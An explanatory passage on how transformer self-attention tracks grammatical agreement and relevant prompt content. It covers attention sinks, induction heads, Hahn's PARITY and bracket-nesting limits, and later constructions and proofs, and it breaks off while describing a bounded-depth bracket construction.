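# The limits of self-attention in tracking sentence structure and relevant prompt content

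## How self-attention relates words, and what it has to track

Self-attention lets each word in a text draw on other words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the first transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, around it in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks mostly processed a text one word at a time and carried a summary forward, so a link between two distant words had to be preserved through every step in between. Self-attention connects any two positions in a single step, regardless of distance. It does this by averaging, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged the drawback of "reduced effective resolution due to averaging attention-weighted positions". An average can include words that are irrelevant to the prediction. Research on the limits of self-attention examines how well transformers exclude such words, both within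 a sentence and across a long prompt.

### Tokens, layers and the running vector

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. (In the examples below, every word is one token.) Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the first transformer and thousands in larger models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between all the layers. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of those cancels it. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the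 next token.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part transforms the information at each position separately, so only attention can move information between positions. It does this through attention heads, which run in parallel and each have their own weights. The first transformer had eight heads per layer, partly to offset the averaging problem, since one head can attend to the subject while another attends to the previous word. Mistral-7B, an open model of modest size, has 1,024 heads in total.

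### The attention formula

At every position, a head multiplies the running vector by three matrices of learned weights and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ that it may read, and then blends the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad\quad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}} \qquad\quad r_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

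The first expression is the score. Its dot product, $q_i \cdot k_j$, is large when the query and key point in the same direction. The divisor is $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of these vectors, 64 in the first transformer. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the divisor typical scores would lie about 8 above or below zero. Since $e^8$ is nearly 3,000, the next step would often put almost all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients would then be too small for training.

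That next step is the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum to give attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores five points higher gets about 148 times. Every token that the head may read gets a weight above zero. The third expression is the result, a weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix maps this average back to full length, and the head adds the mapped vector to the running vector at position $i$.

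A model that generates text must not use later words while it trains to predict the next one. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. In "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "keys" therefore cannot receive information from "cabinet", so the model can compare the two nouns only at "cabinet" or later.

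The formula doesn't depend on word order. If the four words before "cabinet" were shuffled, a single attention layer would return the same result at "cabinet". Apart from the structure that the mask imposes, attention layers are invariant to the order of their input (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*). Models therefore need position encoding. The first transformer added a different pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's starting vector, depending on its position. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, instead learned one extra vector per position. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle proportional to position. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) explains that some pairs complete a rotation every few tokens, which helps distinguish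 neighbouring tokens, while others take thousands of tokens, which helps distinguish regions of a document.

### "The keys to the cabinet are"

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used "The keys to the cabinet" to explain a test of whether neural networks track sentence structure. The correct next word is "are". The model predicts the next word at the last position, "cabinet", so the running vector there must encode that the subject is plural, even though "cabinet" is singular.

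Suppose a single head does this, and its scores at "cabinet" are 3 for "keys", 2 for "cabinet" itself and 0 for each of the other three words. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1 for each of the other three, which add up to 30.5. Dividing by that total gives weights of 0.66 for "keys", 0.24 for "cabinet" and 0.03 for each other word. Suppose also that the value at "keys" carries +1 for plural, the value at "cabinet" carries −1 for singular, and the other words carry 0. The table shows the outcome for these invented scores and for two cases in which "cabinet" scores higher.

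| Score of "keys" | Score of "cabinet" | Weight on "keys" | Weight on "cabinet" | Weight on each other word | Number signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.03 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.01 | −0.44 |

In the top row, the head passes on a weak plural signal because what it read from "cabinet" cancels part of what it read from "keys". In a tie, the two cancel completely, leaving no number information. If "cabinet" leads by a single point, the signal is singular, and the model will favour "is" unless other heads counteract it.

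### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues separate two steps that the example combined. The query and key matrices determine which positions get weight, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those positions. Once "cabinet" has put 0.66 of its weight on "keys", the effect of that weight depends only on the vector at "keys", not on what in the query produced the match.

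This has a drawback, which Elhage and colleagues found in the weights of small one-layer models. A head that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at". It copies the same information from "keep" each time, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They call such cases bugs, though they think the tradeoff is probably worthwhile on balance.

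The separation can also correct a prediction. Suppose an earlier layer has marked "keys" as the subject, and this head's value matrix passes on grammatical number only from marked words. "Cabinet" then contributes 0 instead of −1, and the signal in the bottom row of the table becomes +0.26. The model now predicts the correct verb, even though "cabinet" has nearly three times the attention weight of "keys".

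Some heads in trained models copy grammatical number. In models slightly larger than their smallest, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, isolated one such head in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. At the last position before the verb, this head writes the subject's number along a single direction in the running vector, and a few units in the later feed-forward parts then make plural or singular verbs more likely. When the researchers took this direction from English sentences and added it while the model processed Spanish ones, the predicted verb changed from singular to plural.

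### How heads in successive layers combine

Every head adds its result to the running vector, so a head in one layer can change what a head in a later layer matches or copies. The best-understood case is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. In the text "Dr Okafor arrived late, so the nurse called for Dr", the likely next word is "Okafor", which two heads produce in two steps.

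1. In an early layer, a head at "Okafor" looks one position back and adds to the vector there a note that amounts to "the word before this one was Dr".
2. In a later layer, a head at the second "Dr" forms a query that matches this note. Its weight goes to "Okafor", and it copies that name into the prediction.

One layer cannot do this in the same way because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the vectors at "Okafor" and at the second "Dr" share no information until a head moves some between them. Researchers find induction heads by feeding a model random tokens and then repeating them, so that ordinary word statistics can't help. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages over 1,000 such strings and scores each head from 0 to 1 by how much of its attention weight follows the induction pattern. *In-context Learning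 and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that the mechanism goes beyond literal repetition and plays a major part in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt alone.

Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means switching off or flattening a component to see what the model loses. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero in models that were learning artificial token sequences from the prompt. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion stayed above chance but lost much of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads, picked at random, made little difference.

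In the induction head, the earlier head alters a key. An earlier head could also alter a later head's query, or supply the content that the later head copies. In the last case, information is relayed from one word to another through a third. Elhage and colleagues suggest that relays would allow operations such as reading the subject of the previous clause. Gemma 2B shows signs of a relay. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that information about whether the subject is singular or plural reaches some of the words between the subject and the verb in the middle layers. The head with the largest effect on the verb spreads its weight broadly over the sentence, while another head, with a smaller effect, concentrates on the subject noun.

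### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when there is no relevant token to attend to. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, when the current token has not occurred before, an induction head puts its weight on the first token, whose value vector is so small that copying it has little effect. A token that takes most of a head's weight in this way is called an attention sink.

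Sinks take up a large share of the attention weight. Ran-Milo and colleagues fed 300 passages of 40 tokens to the smallest GPT-2 and looked at layers 4 to 11. On average, positions in the second half of a passage gave 0.56 of their weight to the first token. Oskin puts the share in Mistral-7B at about 60 percent, using a broader count that includes the opening stretch of the text, line breaks and any other token that takes an outsized share. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that training produces sinks because they keep a model from mixing its tokens together too much.

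We can add a sink to the worked example as a start-of-text token with a score of 5 and a value of zero. It takes 0.83 of the weight, leaving 0.11 for "keys" and 0.04 for "cabinet". The ratio between the two nouns' weights is unchanged, and the signal still favours "are", but more weakly. Anyone who treats the raw weights as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that the head hardly used "keys".

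### Finding the word that governs a grammatical choice

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and the links in a sentence form its parse tree. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the tree links "are" directly to "keys". "Cabinet" is connected to "keys" through "to" and has no direct link to the verb, although it is right next to "are". Linzen and colleagues call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject.

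Agreement is a weak test of syntax when a sentence has no attractors. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads word by word, to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83 percent of cases. A version that saw only the common nouns erred in 4.2 percent, so about 95 percent of cases can be predicted without syntax. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5 percent for singular subjects and 5.4 percent for plural ones, and with four attractors it reached 17.6 percent. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) describes the same weakness in later language models. Their accuracy drops when an attractor intervenes, and they take longer in training to reach their best performance on such sentences.

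*A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) recounts that people also make agreement errors, sometimes continuing "the key to the cabinets" with "are". One psychological theory explains this in terms very close to the attention formula. On reading "are", a person searches memory with the cues "subject" and "plural". "Key" matches one cue and "cabinets" matches the other, so the search may return the wrong noun. The cues correspond to a query, and the features of the remembered words correspond to keys. Timkey and Linzen built a small network with a single attention head and tested it on about 17,000 subject-verb pairs. At the verb, the head gave its largest weight to the subject more often than expected by chance, though it was not explicitly trained to do so. Ten of the fifteen training runs did, however, include an extra task of labelling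 words by grammatical role. Predicting "are" is harder than reading it, because the model does not yet have the verb's cues and has to form the query from "cabinets".

According to *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), the human error shows up reliably in reading only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical. Plural "keys" with singular "cabinet" is therefore not the arrangement that most often causes it.

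Three kinds of test recur in this research. The simplest measures only behaviour and uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, with only one of them grammatical. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use a stricter variant in which the model must prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and also "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Early in training, their models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so they would have been right half the time if each sentence were scored separately, but they failed the stricter test.

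A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of a sentence, such as the number of its subject or its whole parse tree, from another model's internal states. *Under the Hood* (2018) used probes, which it called diagnostic classifiers, to study how recurrent networks track agreement. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it.

Researchers test this by intervening on a component, either through ablation or through patching, which replaces its output with the output it had on a different sentence. Yao and colleagues did both to one of the 128 heads in pythia-1b, a small open model, using 192 pairs built like "The guard near the doctors". Without intervention, the model favoured the right verb by an average of 3.48 in log probability, or odds of roughly 32 to 1. When they held the head's output at its average over many sentences, the gap shrank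 to 1.15, or about 3 to 1. When they replaced it with the output the head had produced for the opposite subject, the gap fell to −1.25, meaning the model preferred the wrong verb. In this model, and for this kind of sentence, one head carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, ran patching experiments across 29 languages and five model families. They found that within a given model, languages that inflect their verbs for person and number tend to depend on overlapping sets of heads. However, each prompt supplied a pronoun and a verb to conjugate, with no competing nouns. The overlap is therefore better evidence of how models produce the right ending than of how they find the subject.

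### Finding the passage that governs an answer

Self-attention also has to work across much longer text. Suppose someone pastes a long contract into a prompt and asks how much notice a tenant must give. The clause that answers the question is the evidence. Another clause, on how much notice a landlord must give, is a distractor, which is irrelevant to the question but may draw the model's attention. The attention formula is the same as before. At the position where the answer begins, some head has to give weight to the evidence, or to a position that has already gathered its content, and copy the right part.

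Here, though, there are thousands of candidates, compared with five in the agreement example. Their softmax weights must sum to one, so the weight on the evidence can shrink, which researchers call dilution. No parse tree connects the question to the clause either, so attention has to match them by content, and the landlord's clause has much the same content as the tenant's.

One way to make the match is through heads that copy from earlier occurrences of a word, since they can link "notice" in the question to "notice" in the contract. Oskin examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from novels. Excluding attention sinks, about half of the attention weight stayed within the nearest 64 tokens, and under a fifth went to content words further back. The distant reading that helped predict the next word came mainly from a small group of heads in layers 15 to 22, which find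 an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In longer documents, the models he tested could find a distant passage if it shared a word with the question. They mostly missed distant passages that the question described in different words, though they could find such passages when they were near.

### Four views of the limits

Researchers explain the failures at these two jobs in four ways. The first is that the architecture imposes a limit. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) argued mathematically that self-attention cannot track unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets, unless the number of layers or heads grows with the length of the input. The second is that this limit exists but lies beyond anything people actually say or write. Hahn also took the practical success of transformers as a sign that models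 too weak for such formal languages may still approximate natural language well. The third is that the limit comes from training, because suitable weights exist but ordinary next-word prediction does not reliably find them. The fourth is that the evidence may be misleading. If attention weights are a poor guide to what a model relies on, then a head that puts most of its weight on "cabinet" may not hurt the model's prediction, and one that puts most of its weight on "keys" may not help it.

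## The case that attention cannot follow unlimited nesting

English grammar sets no limit on how many clauses can be nested inside one another. In "The keys that the guard that the owner hired lost are missing", three subjects come before the first verb, and their verbs follow in reverse order. To predict "are", a model has to identify "keys" as the subject despite the two complete subject-verb pairs in between. Hahn asked whether a transformer of fixed size could track such nesting at any depth, using two artificial languages instead of English.

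### Brackets and repeated negation

The Dyck language is the set of correctly nested bracket strings. With round and square brackets, it includes "([])" but not "([)]". An opening bracket is like a subject waiting for its verb, and each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language (the standard formal model of nested phrases) can be built from a Dyck language by filtering its strings and renaming the symbols. A model that can't handle brackets at every depth will therefore struggle with nested structure in general.

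PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It models repeated negation, in which each added "not true" reverses the meaning, so "It is not true that it is not true that the door is locked" means that the door is locked. A machine with two states can solve PARITY by switching state at every 1. PARITY involves no nesting, but it is as sensitive to its input as a task can be, because changing any single symbol changes the answer.

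A task is expressible if some setting of a transformer's weights performs it at every length. This section covers only whether these tasks are expressible, not whether training would find such a setting.

### Capturing every head

Hahn's strongest result is about hard attention, where a head reads only the position with the highest score, or the earliest such position in a tie. This is a simplification of the soft attention that softmax produces. Hahn defended it by citing studies in which trained heads put most of their weight on one or a few positions.

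For any hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads, the proof constructs strings that it must get wrong. Consider one head at one position in the first layer. Its score for another position depends on the symbol there, so we can rank every combination of position and symbol. Suppose a 1 at position 7 would score highest. If we fix position 7 to 1, the head reads position 7 whatever the rest of the string contains.

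But there are heads at all $n$ positions, and if each needed its own fixed symbol, none would be left free. Hahn proved that fixing a small share of the string is enough:

1. Where many heads have the same position among their top candidates, fix that position to the value that captures the most heads.
2. List the top $k$ candidates of each remaining head, and fix a small share of positions at random. The chance of missing all $k$ candidates falls exponentially as $k$ grows, and each head shares candidates with only a limited number of others. Under these conditions a theorem of probability, the Lovász local lemma, guarantees that some choice of fixed symbols captures every head at once.
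3. Each vector leaving the first layer now depends on a bounded number of input symbols. Replace the layer with a function of those symbols and feed the result directly into the next layer.
4. Repeat until no attention layers remain.

The output now depends on at most $c$ symbols, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string. The proof can leave any share of the string free below 100 percent. To leave 90 percent free in a two-layer model, for instance, it fixes about 5 percent at each layer.

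For PARITY, the contradiction is immediate because a long enough string has a free symbol outside the $c$ that affect the output. Flipping that symbol changes the correct answer but not the output. For brackets, Hahn begins by fixing the first fifth of the string to "(" and the last fifth to ")". The middle can still make the whole string balanced or unbalanced, but the output again depends on too few symbols to distinguish the two cases. This argument holds even with one type of bracket.

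The proof may require extremely long strings. If each vector depends on $c$ symbols before the proof removes a layer, it may depend on $c(2^c kH + 1)$ afterwards, where $H$ is the number of heads. With $c = 1$, eight heads and $k = 100$, the formula gives 1,601. Using 1,601 as $c$ for the next layer gives a number with hundreds of digits. The theorem therefore establishes what happens as strings grow without limit, but the proof does not show that attention fails at any length someone could test.

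### Languages that escape the argument

The argument works only against languages in which fixing a modest share of the symbols cannot determine whether a string belongs to the language. It does not work against the set of strings containing only 1s, for example. A head can look for a 0 anywhere in the string, and the model rejects the string if the head finds one. Fixing a single symbol to 0 makes the model ignore the other symbols, but they no longer affect the correct answer. The argument also fails for strings of $a$s followed by an equal number of $b$s. One head finds the end of the string, which gives the midpoint, and another looks for a $b$ before the midpoint or an $a$ after it.

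Hard attention can recognise some languages that link distant symbols in nested pairs. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) describes a two-layer model that recognises palindromes. The first layer compares each symbol with its mirror image, and the second looks for a mismatch. A symbol's position and the length of the string are enough to locate its partner, without checking the symbols in between as matching brackets would require.

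Hao and colleagues also proved a broader limit. Hard-attention transformers can recognise only languages in AC⁰, the class that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can handle with a fixed depth and a size that grows polynomially with the input length. This class excludes PARITY and the Dyck languages. The result depends on each head choosing a single position. If a head instead averages all the positions tied for the highest score, the transformer can count, and it can recognise balanced brackets of one type.

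*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. Each "(" counts as +1 and each ")" as −1. At every position, a first-layer attention head averages the values so far. A negative average means that there have been more closing brackets than opening ones, and the feed-forward network records the size of that average as an error. In "())(", the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, so the third position records an error of 1/3. The second layer averages the errors, which gives 1/12 at the end of the string. The string is balanced only if the average error and the final average from the first layer are both zero.

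A count cannot distinguish "([)]" from "([])", so handling two types of bracket takes more than counting. For unlimited depth, *The Transformer Cookbook* refers readers to earlier work on extending such constructions. Averaging models are also limited. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) places those with floating-point numbers inside TC⁰, a larger class whose fixed-depth circuits may also contain gates that take a majority vote.

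### One symbol among many

Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, which real transformers use. Changing any one symbol except the last in an input of $n$ symbols shifts the vector at the final position by at most a constant divided by $n$, written $O(1/n)$.

The reason lies in the softmax total. If every score lies between $-A$ and $A$, the largest weight that any one token can receive is

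$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

Before the first layer, only the vector at the changed symbol differs. At every other position, this difference changes each head's output by at most order $1/n$. In the next layer, a head averages over many vectors that have each changed by about $1/n$ and one that has changed a lot but has little weight, so its output again changes by order $1/n$. The same reasoning applies to any fixed number of layers, although the constant grows with each one.

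The table shows the weight on one token when all scores are equal, and when that token leads every other by five points.

| Tokens | Weight with equal scores | Weight with a five-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.015 |

If scores must lie between −2.5 and 2.5, a token can lead the others by at most five points. That lead is enough to keep its attention weight high in a 10-token input, but it helps very little in a 10,000-token input. If scores could run from −10 to 10, the bound on a single weight would stay above 1, and so rule out nothing, until the input reached about 485 million tokens.

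Hahn then applied the bound to prediction. In the PARITY version, a random process emits 0s and 1s and may stop only after an even number of 1s. Predicting the next symbol therefore requires tracking whether the number of 1s so far is even. Changing any one symbol makes an even string odd but moves the model's final vector by only $O(1/n)$. As strings get longer, the predictions after even and odd strings become indistinguishable, and the model ends up doing no better than one that uses only the overall frequency of each symbol.

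If a closing bracket follows "([]", it must be ")", but if one follows "[[]", it must be "]". Only the first symbol distinguishes the two strings. When the deciding bracket lies in a long string, changing it barely affects the model's predictions, so the model can only pick between round and square at chance. Each such guess adds $\log 2$ (one bit) to the cross-entropy, a measure of loss that rises as the model gives the right answer less probability. Hahn showed that these positions occur at a constant rate, so the average loss stays above the best possible by a fixed amount however long the strings get. A recurrent network does not have this problem in principle, since one symbol can completely change its stored state.

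This limits a model's confidence but not its accuracy, since a model could give the right answer a probability of 0.5001 every time and never make a mistake. Hahn explained that a stronger result would be hard to get because a proof that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would separate two classes of circuits, LTC⁰ and NC¹. Researchers widely believe that these classes are different but had long been unable to prove it. The connection is roughly that a head can average its inputs and the feed-forward part can compare the average with a cut-off, as a threshold gate does. An impossibility proof for all such transformers would therefore also apply to fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates.

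### An exact solution to PARITY

PARITY was a poor candidate for such a proof, because threshold gates can compute it. One row of gates tests whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The next step alternately adds and subtracts the results. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) adapted this idea to build a two-layer transformer that solves PARITY at every length. It outputs its answer at an extra token at position 0, before the string.

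1. A head with equal scores averages over all positions. This gives $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s and $n$ counts the extra token.
2. The position encoding supplies $i/n$ at position $i$. The feed-forward part compares it with $k/n$ and puts a mark of size $1/n$ at the one position where $i = k$.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and they read the mark with opposite signs. Their sum is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if it is even.

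In the string "110", the mark lands on position 2, which is even, so the signal is negative. When $n$ is even, the signal is exactly

$$s = \pm\frac{2\tanh(c)}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. One factor of $1/n$ comes from the size of the mark and the other from the attention weight on it. With $c = 1$, the probability of the correct answer is about 0.504 for 10 tokens, 0.50004 for 100 and 0.500000004 for 10,000. Chiang and Cholak implemented the model and got perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, with a cross-entropy that approached the one bit of a coin toss.

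So transformers can give correct answers on PARITY, but under Hahn's assumptions the margin still vanishes. The margin also matters inside a model. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that if one part of a model produces values only $1/n$ apart, a later part that needs a fixed gap between "yes" and "no" cannot use them.

### Ways round the bound

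The $O(1/n)$ bound assumes that the number of layers and heads and the size of the weights do not grow with the input, and that position encodings stay bounded. It also assumes that the operations at each position are smooth, meaning that a small change in their input cannot cause a disproportionately large change in their output. Yang and colleagues list four known ways around the bound, each of which drops an assumption: layer normalisation, scaled scores, rounding, and position encodings that grow with the input.

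Most transformers include layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, this can enlarge any difference, however small. For example, a vector holding only the signal and its negative, such as (0.0001, −0.0001), becomes (1, −1). Chiang and Cholak proved that with $\epsilon = 0$, a model that recognises a language can bring its cross-entropy as close to zero as we like. In practice $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero, so the bound applies again. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$, the value they used in their training experiments, normalising a two-number vector that holds the PARITY signal above would raise the signal to 0.98 at 10 tokens, but only to 0.05 at 100 and 0.000005 at 10,000.

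Scaling the scores is more practical. Chiang and Cholak multiplied every score by $\log n$ before the softmax, so a token's lead grows with the number of tokens. A token that leads by one point before scaling then gets just over half the weight at any length (0.53 at 10 tokens and 0.50 at 10,000). They tested this on FIRST, the task of telling whether a string begins with a 1. The bound applies to this task too, since one symbol decides the answer. When trained on strings of 10 symbols and tested on strings of 1,000, standard transformers did hardly better than guessing, while those with scaled scores reached perfect accuracy.

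They also found that scaling helped with real text. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, it raised the BLEU score (a translation score out of 100) from 11.4 to 12.4 for models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. When training and test sentences had the same range of lengths, scaling made no significant difference (32.6 without it and 32.5 with it). Finding a subject is closer to FIRST than to PARITY because the answer depends on one or a few words among many, so a head that can keep its weight on those words helps a great deal. Scaling alone does not help a model count every symbol in a string.

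Hahn's setting also requires the model to answer after a fixed number of layers, without writing intermediate steps that it can read back. A model that can write such steps can compute PARITY by combining only a few earlier results at a time. In the experiments reported in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), models that had to answer directly failed to learn the parity of 8, 16 or 32 relevant bits, while models trained with correct intermediate results learned all three. More generally, *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a recent proof that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough steps. The limits in this section therefore apply to a single pass, as when a model predicts the next word of a sentence.

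### How many layers PARITY needs

Chiang and Cholak's solution left open whether one layer would be enough. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that it is not, so two layers are the minimum.

Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of positions at which flipping a symbol changes the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. For PARITY it is $n$, the highest possible value. In a one-layer transformer, each head's result is one sum divided by another, and each input symbol contributes a separate term to both sums. A feed-forward part of fixed size can combine these results only in a limited way. Kozachinskiy and colleagues showed that the average sensitivity of the output is then at most about $\sqrt{n}$, apart from powers of $\log n$. A majority vote has an average sensitivity of about $\sqrt{n}$, because flipping one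 vote changes the outcome only when the count is nearly tied. For strings of 10,000 symbols, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, and the average sensitivity of PARITY is 10,000.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, found the exact price of staying with one layer. Without a feed-forward part, the parity of $k$ bits takes exactly $k$ heads, however wide the vectors and however precise the numbers. The simplest case, one head and two bits, shows why. Multiplying the head's output by its softmax total, which is always positive, leaves the sign unchanged and gives a sum $F(x_1, x_2)$ in which each term depends on at most one bit. It follows that

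$$F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0)$$

PARITY requires the two terms on the left to have one sign and the two on the right to have the opposite sign, which is impossible. With more heads, the same cancellation occurs whenever there are more bits than heads.

A more powerful readout can make up for missing heads. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, allowed the layer's output to pass through a rational function, a ratio of two polynomials. Hsu proved that to compute the parity of $n$ bits, the number of heads times the degree of that function must be at least $n/4$. With ten heads and 1,000 bits, the degree must be at least 25.

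With more layers, the difficulty is making the solution realistic. Chiang and Cholak's encoding $i/n$ depends on the string's full length, which a model generating text doesn't know in advance. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence by adding a layer, but their model needs every position to attend to the whole string, and they set no limit on how fast the position encoding grows. The four-layer model of Kozachinskiy and colleagues removes both drawbacks.

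| Softmax construction | Layers | Position encoding | Works with a causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Depends on total length | No |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | Independent of length, no limit on growth | No |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Independent of length, polynomial growth | Yes |

In the last two constructions, if a string contains 37 ones, the model gives position 37 the highest score and reads from its encoding whether 37 is odd or even. In the four-layer version, the highest score's lead over the others grows as fast as $n^6$, so nearly all the weight goes to one position and the signal stays close to +1 or −1 at any length. Hahn's bound does not apply because the position encodings grow with the string, unlike those in common use. The sine and cosine values of the first transformer stay between −1 and 1, and rotary encoding rotates queries and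 keys without lengthening them. A standard model with a positive $\epsilon$ and unscaled scores is therefore still subject to the $O(1/n)$ bound, but the constants are so large that the bound alone cannot explain an error in a sentence of twenty words.

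## The case that attention can capture the grammar people use

Hahn's proofs concern strings and nesting that grow without limit, but nobody speaks or writes sentences like that. Linguists distinguish competence, the abstract rules of a language, from performance, the way people use it. Competence includes nesting of any depth, but as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, people rarely go beyond three levels. A model could therefore track the structure of almost every sentence people use without solving Hahn's task.

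### How deeply people nest clauses

Centre-embedding, the relevant kind of nesting, puts one clause in the middle of another, separating the outer subject from its verb. *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analysed 119 sentences with more than one level of centre-embedding, from seven European languages. The deepest written examples had three levels, and speech had practically no multiple centre-embedding. Karlsson also found no case of one object relative clause inside another, as in "The keys that the guard that the owner hired lost are missing". Three levels inside a main clause leave about four subjects without their verbs at once.

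*On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) reports no sharp cut-off in embedding depth, even up to 20 levels, across about 536 million parsed sentences in 17 languages. This does not overturn Karlsson's limit on centre-embedding, because the study counted every clause inside another clause, wherever it came. "The girl who likes cars that run fast has arrived" is two levels deep by this measure, but only "girl" is separated from its verb by an embedded clause, because "likes" comes before the second embedded clause begins. Some of the deepest examples also came from garbled text, such as badly processed tables. Still, Blasi and colleagues rightly point out that small collections can miss very rare sentences.

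### Matching brackets up to a fixed depth

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020), which Hahn co-wrote, models this kind of nesting with a Dyck language that caps depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), Yao, Peng and colleagues proved that transformers can handle such a language for any number of bracket types and any maximum depth $D$. They gave two constructions, one for checking a complete string and one for predicting the next symbol.

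If we write a plural subject and its verb as a pair of round brackets, and a singular subject and its verb as a pair of square ones, the sentence "The keys that the guard loses and the owner finds are old" becomes "([][])", which has a maximum depth of 2.

| | keys | guard | loses | owner | finds | are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | ] | [ | ] | ) |
| After layer 1 | unmatched | matched | matched | matched | matched | unmatched |
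| After layer 2 | matched | matched | matched | matched | matched | matched |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The checking construction uses hard attention and $D+1$ layers, so three layers here. In each of the first $D$ layers, one head finds the nearest unmatched bracket to the left and another finds the nearest one to the right. The left-hand head gives position $j$ the score

$$\frac{j}{n} - m_j$$

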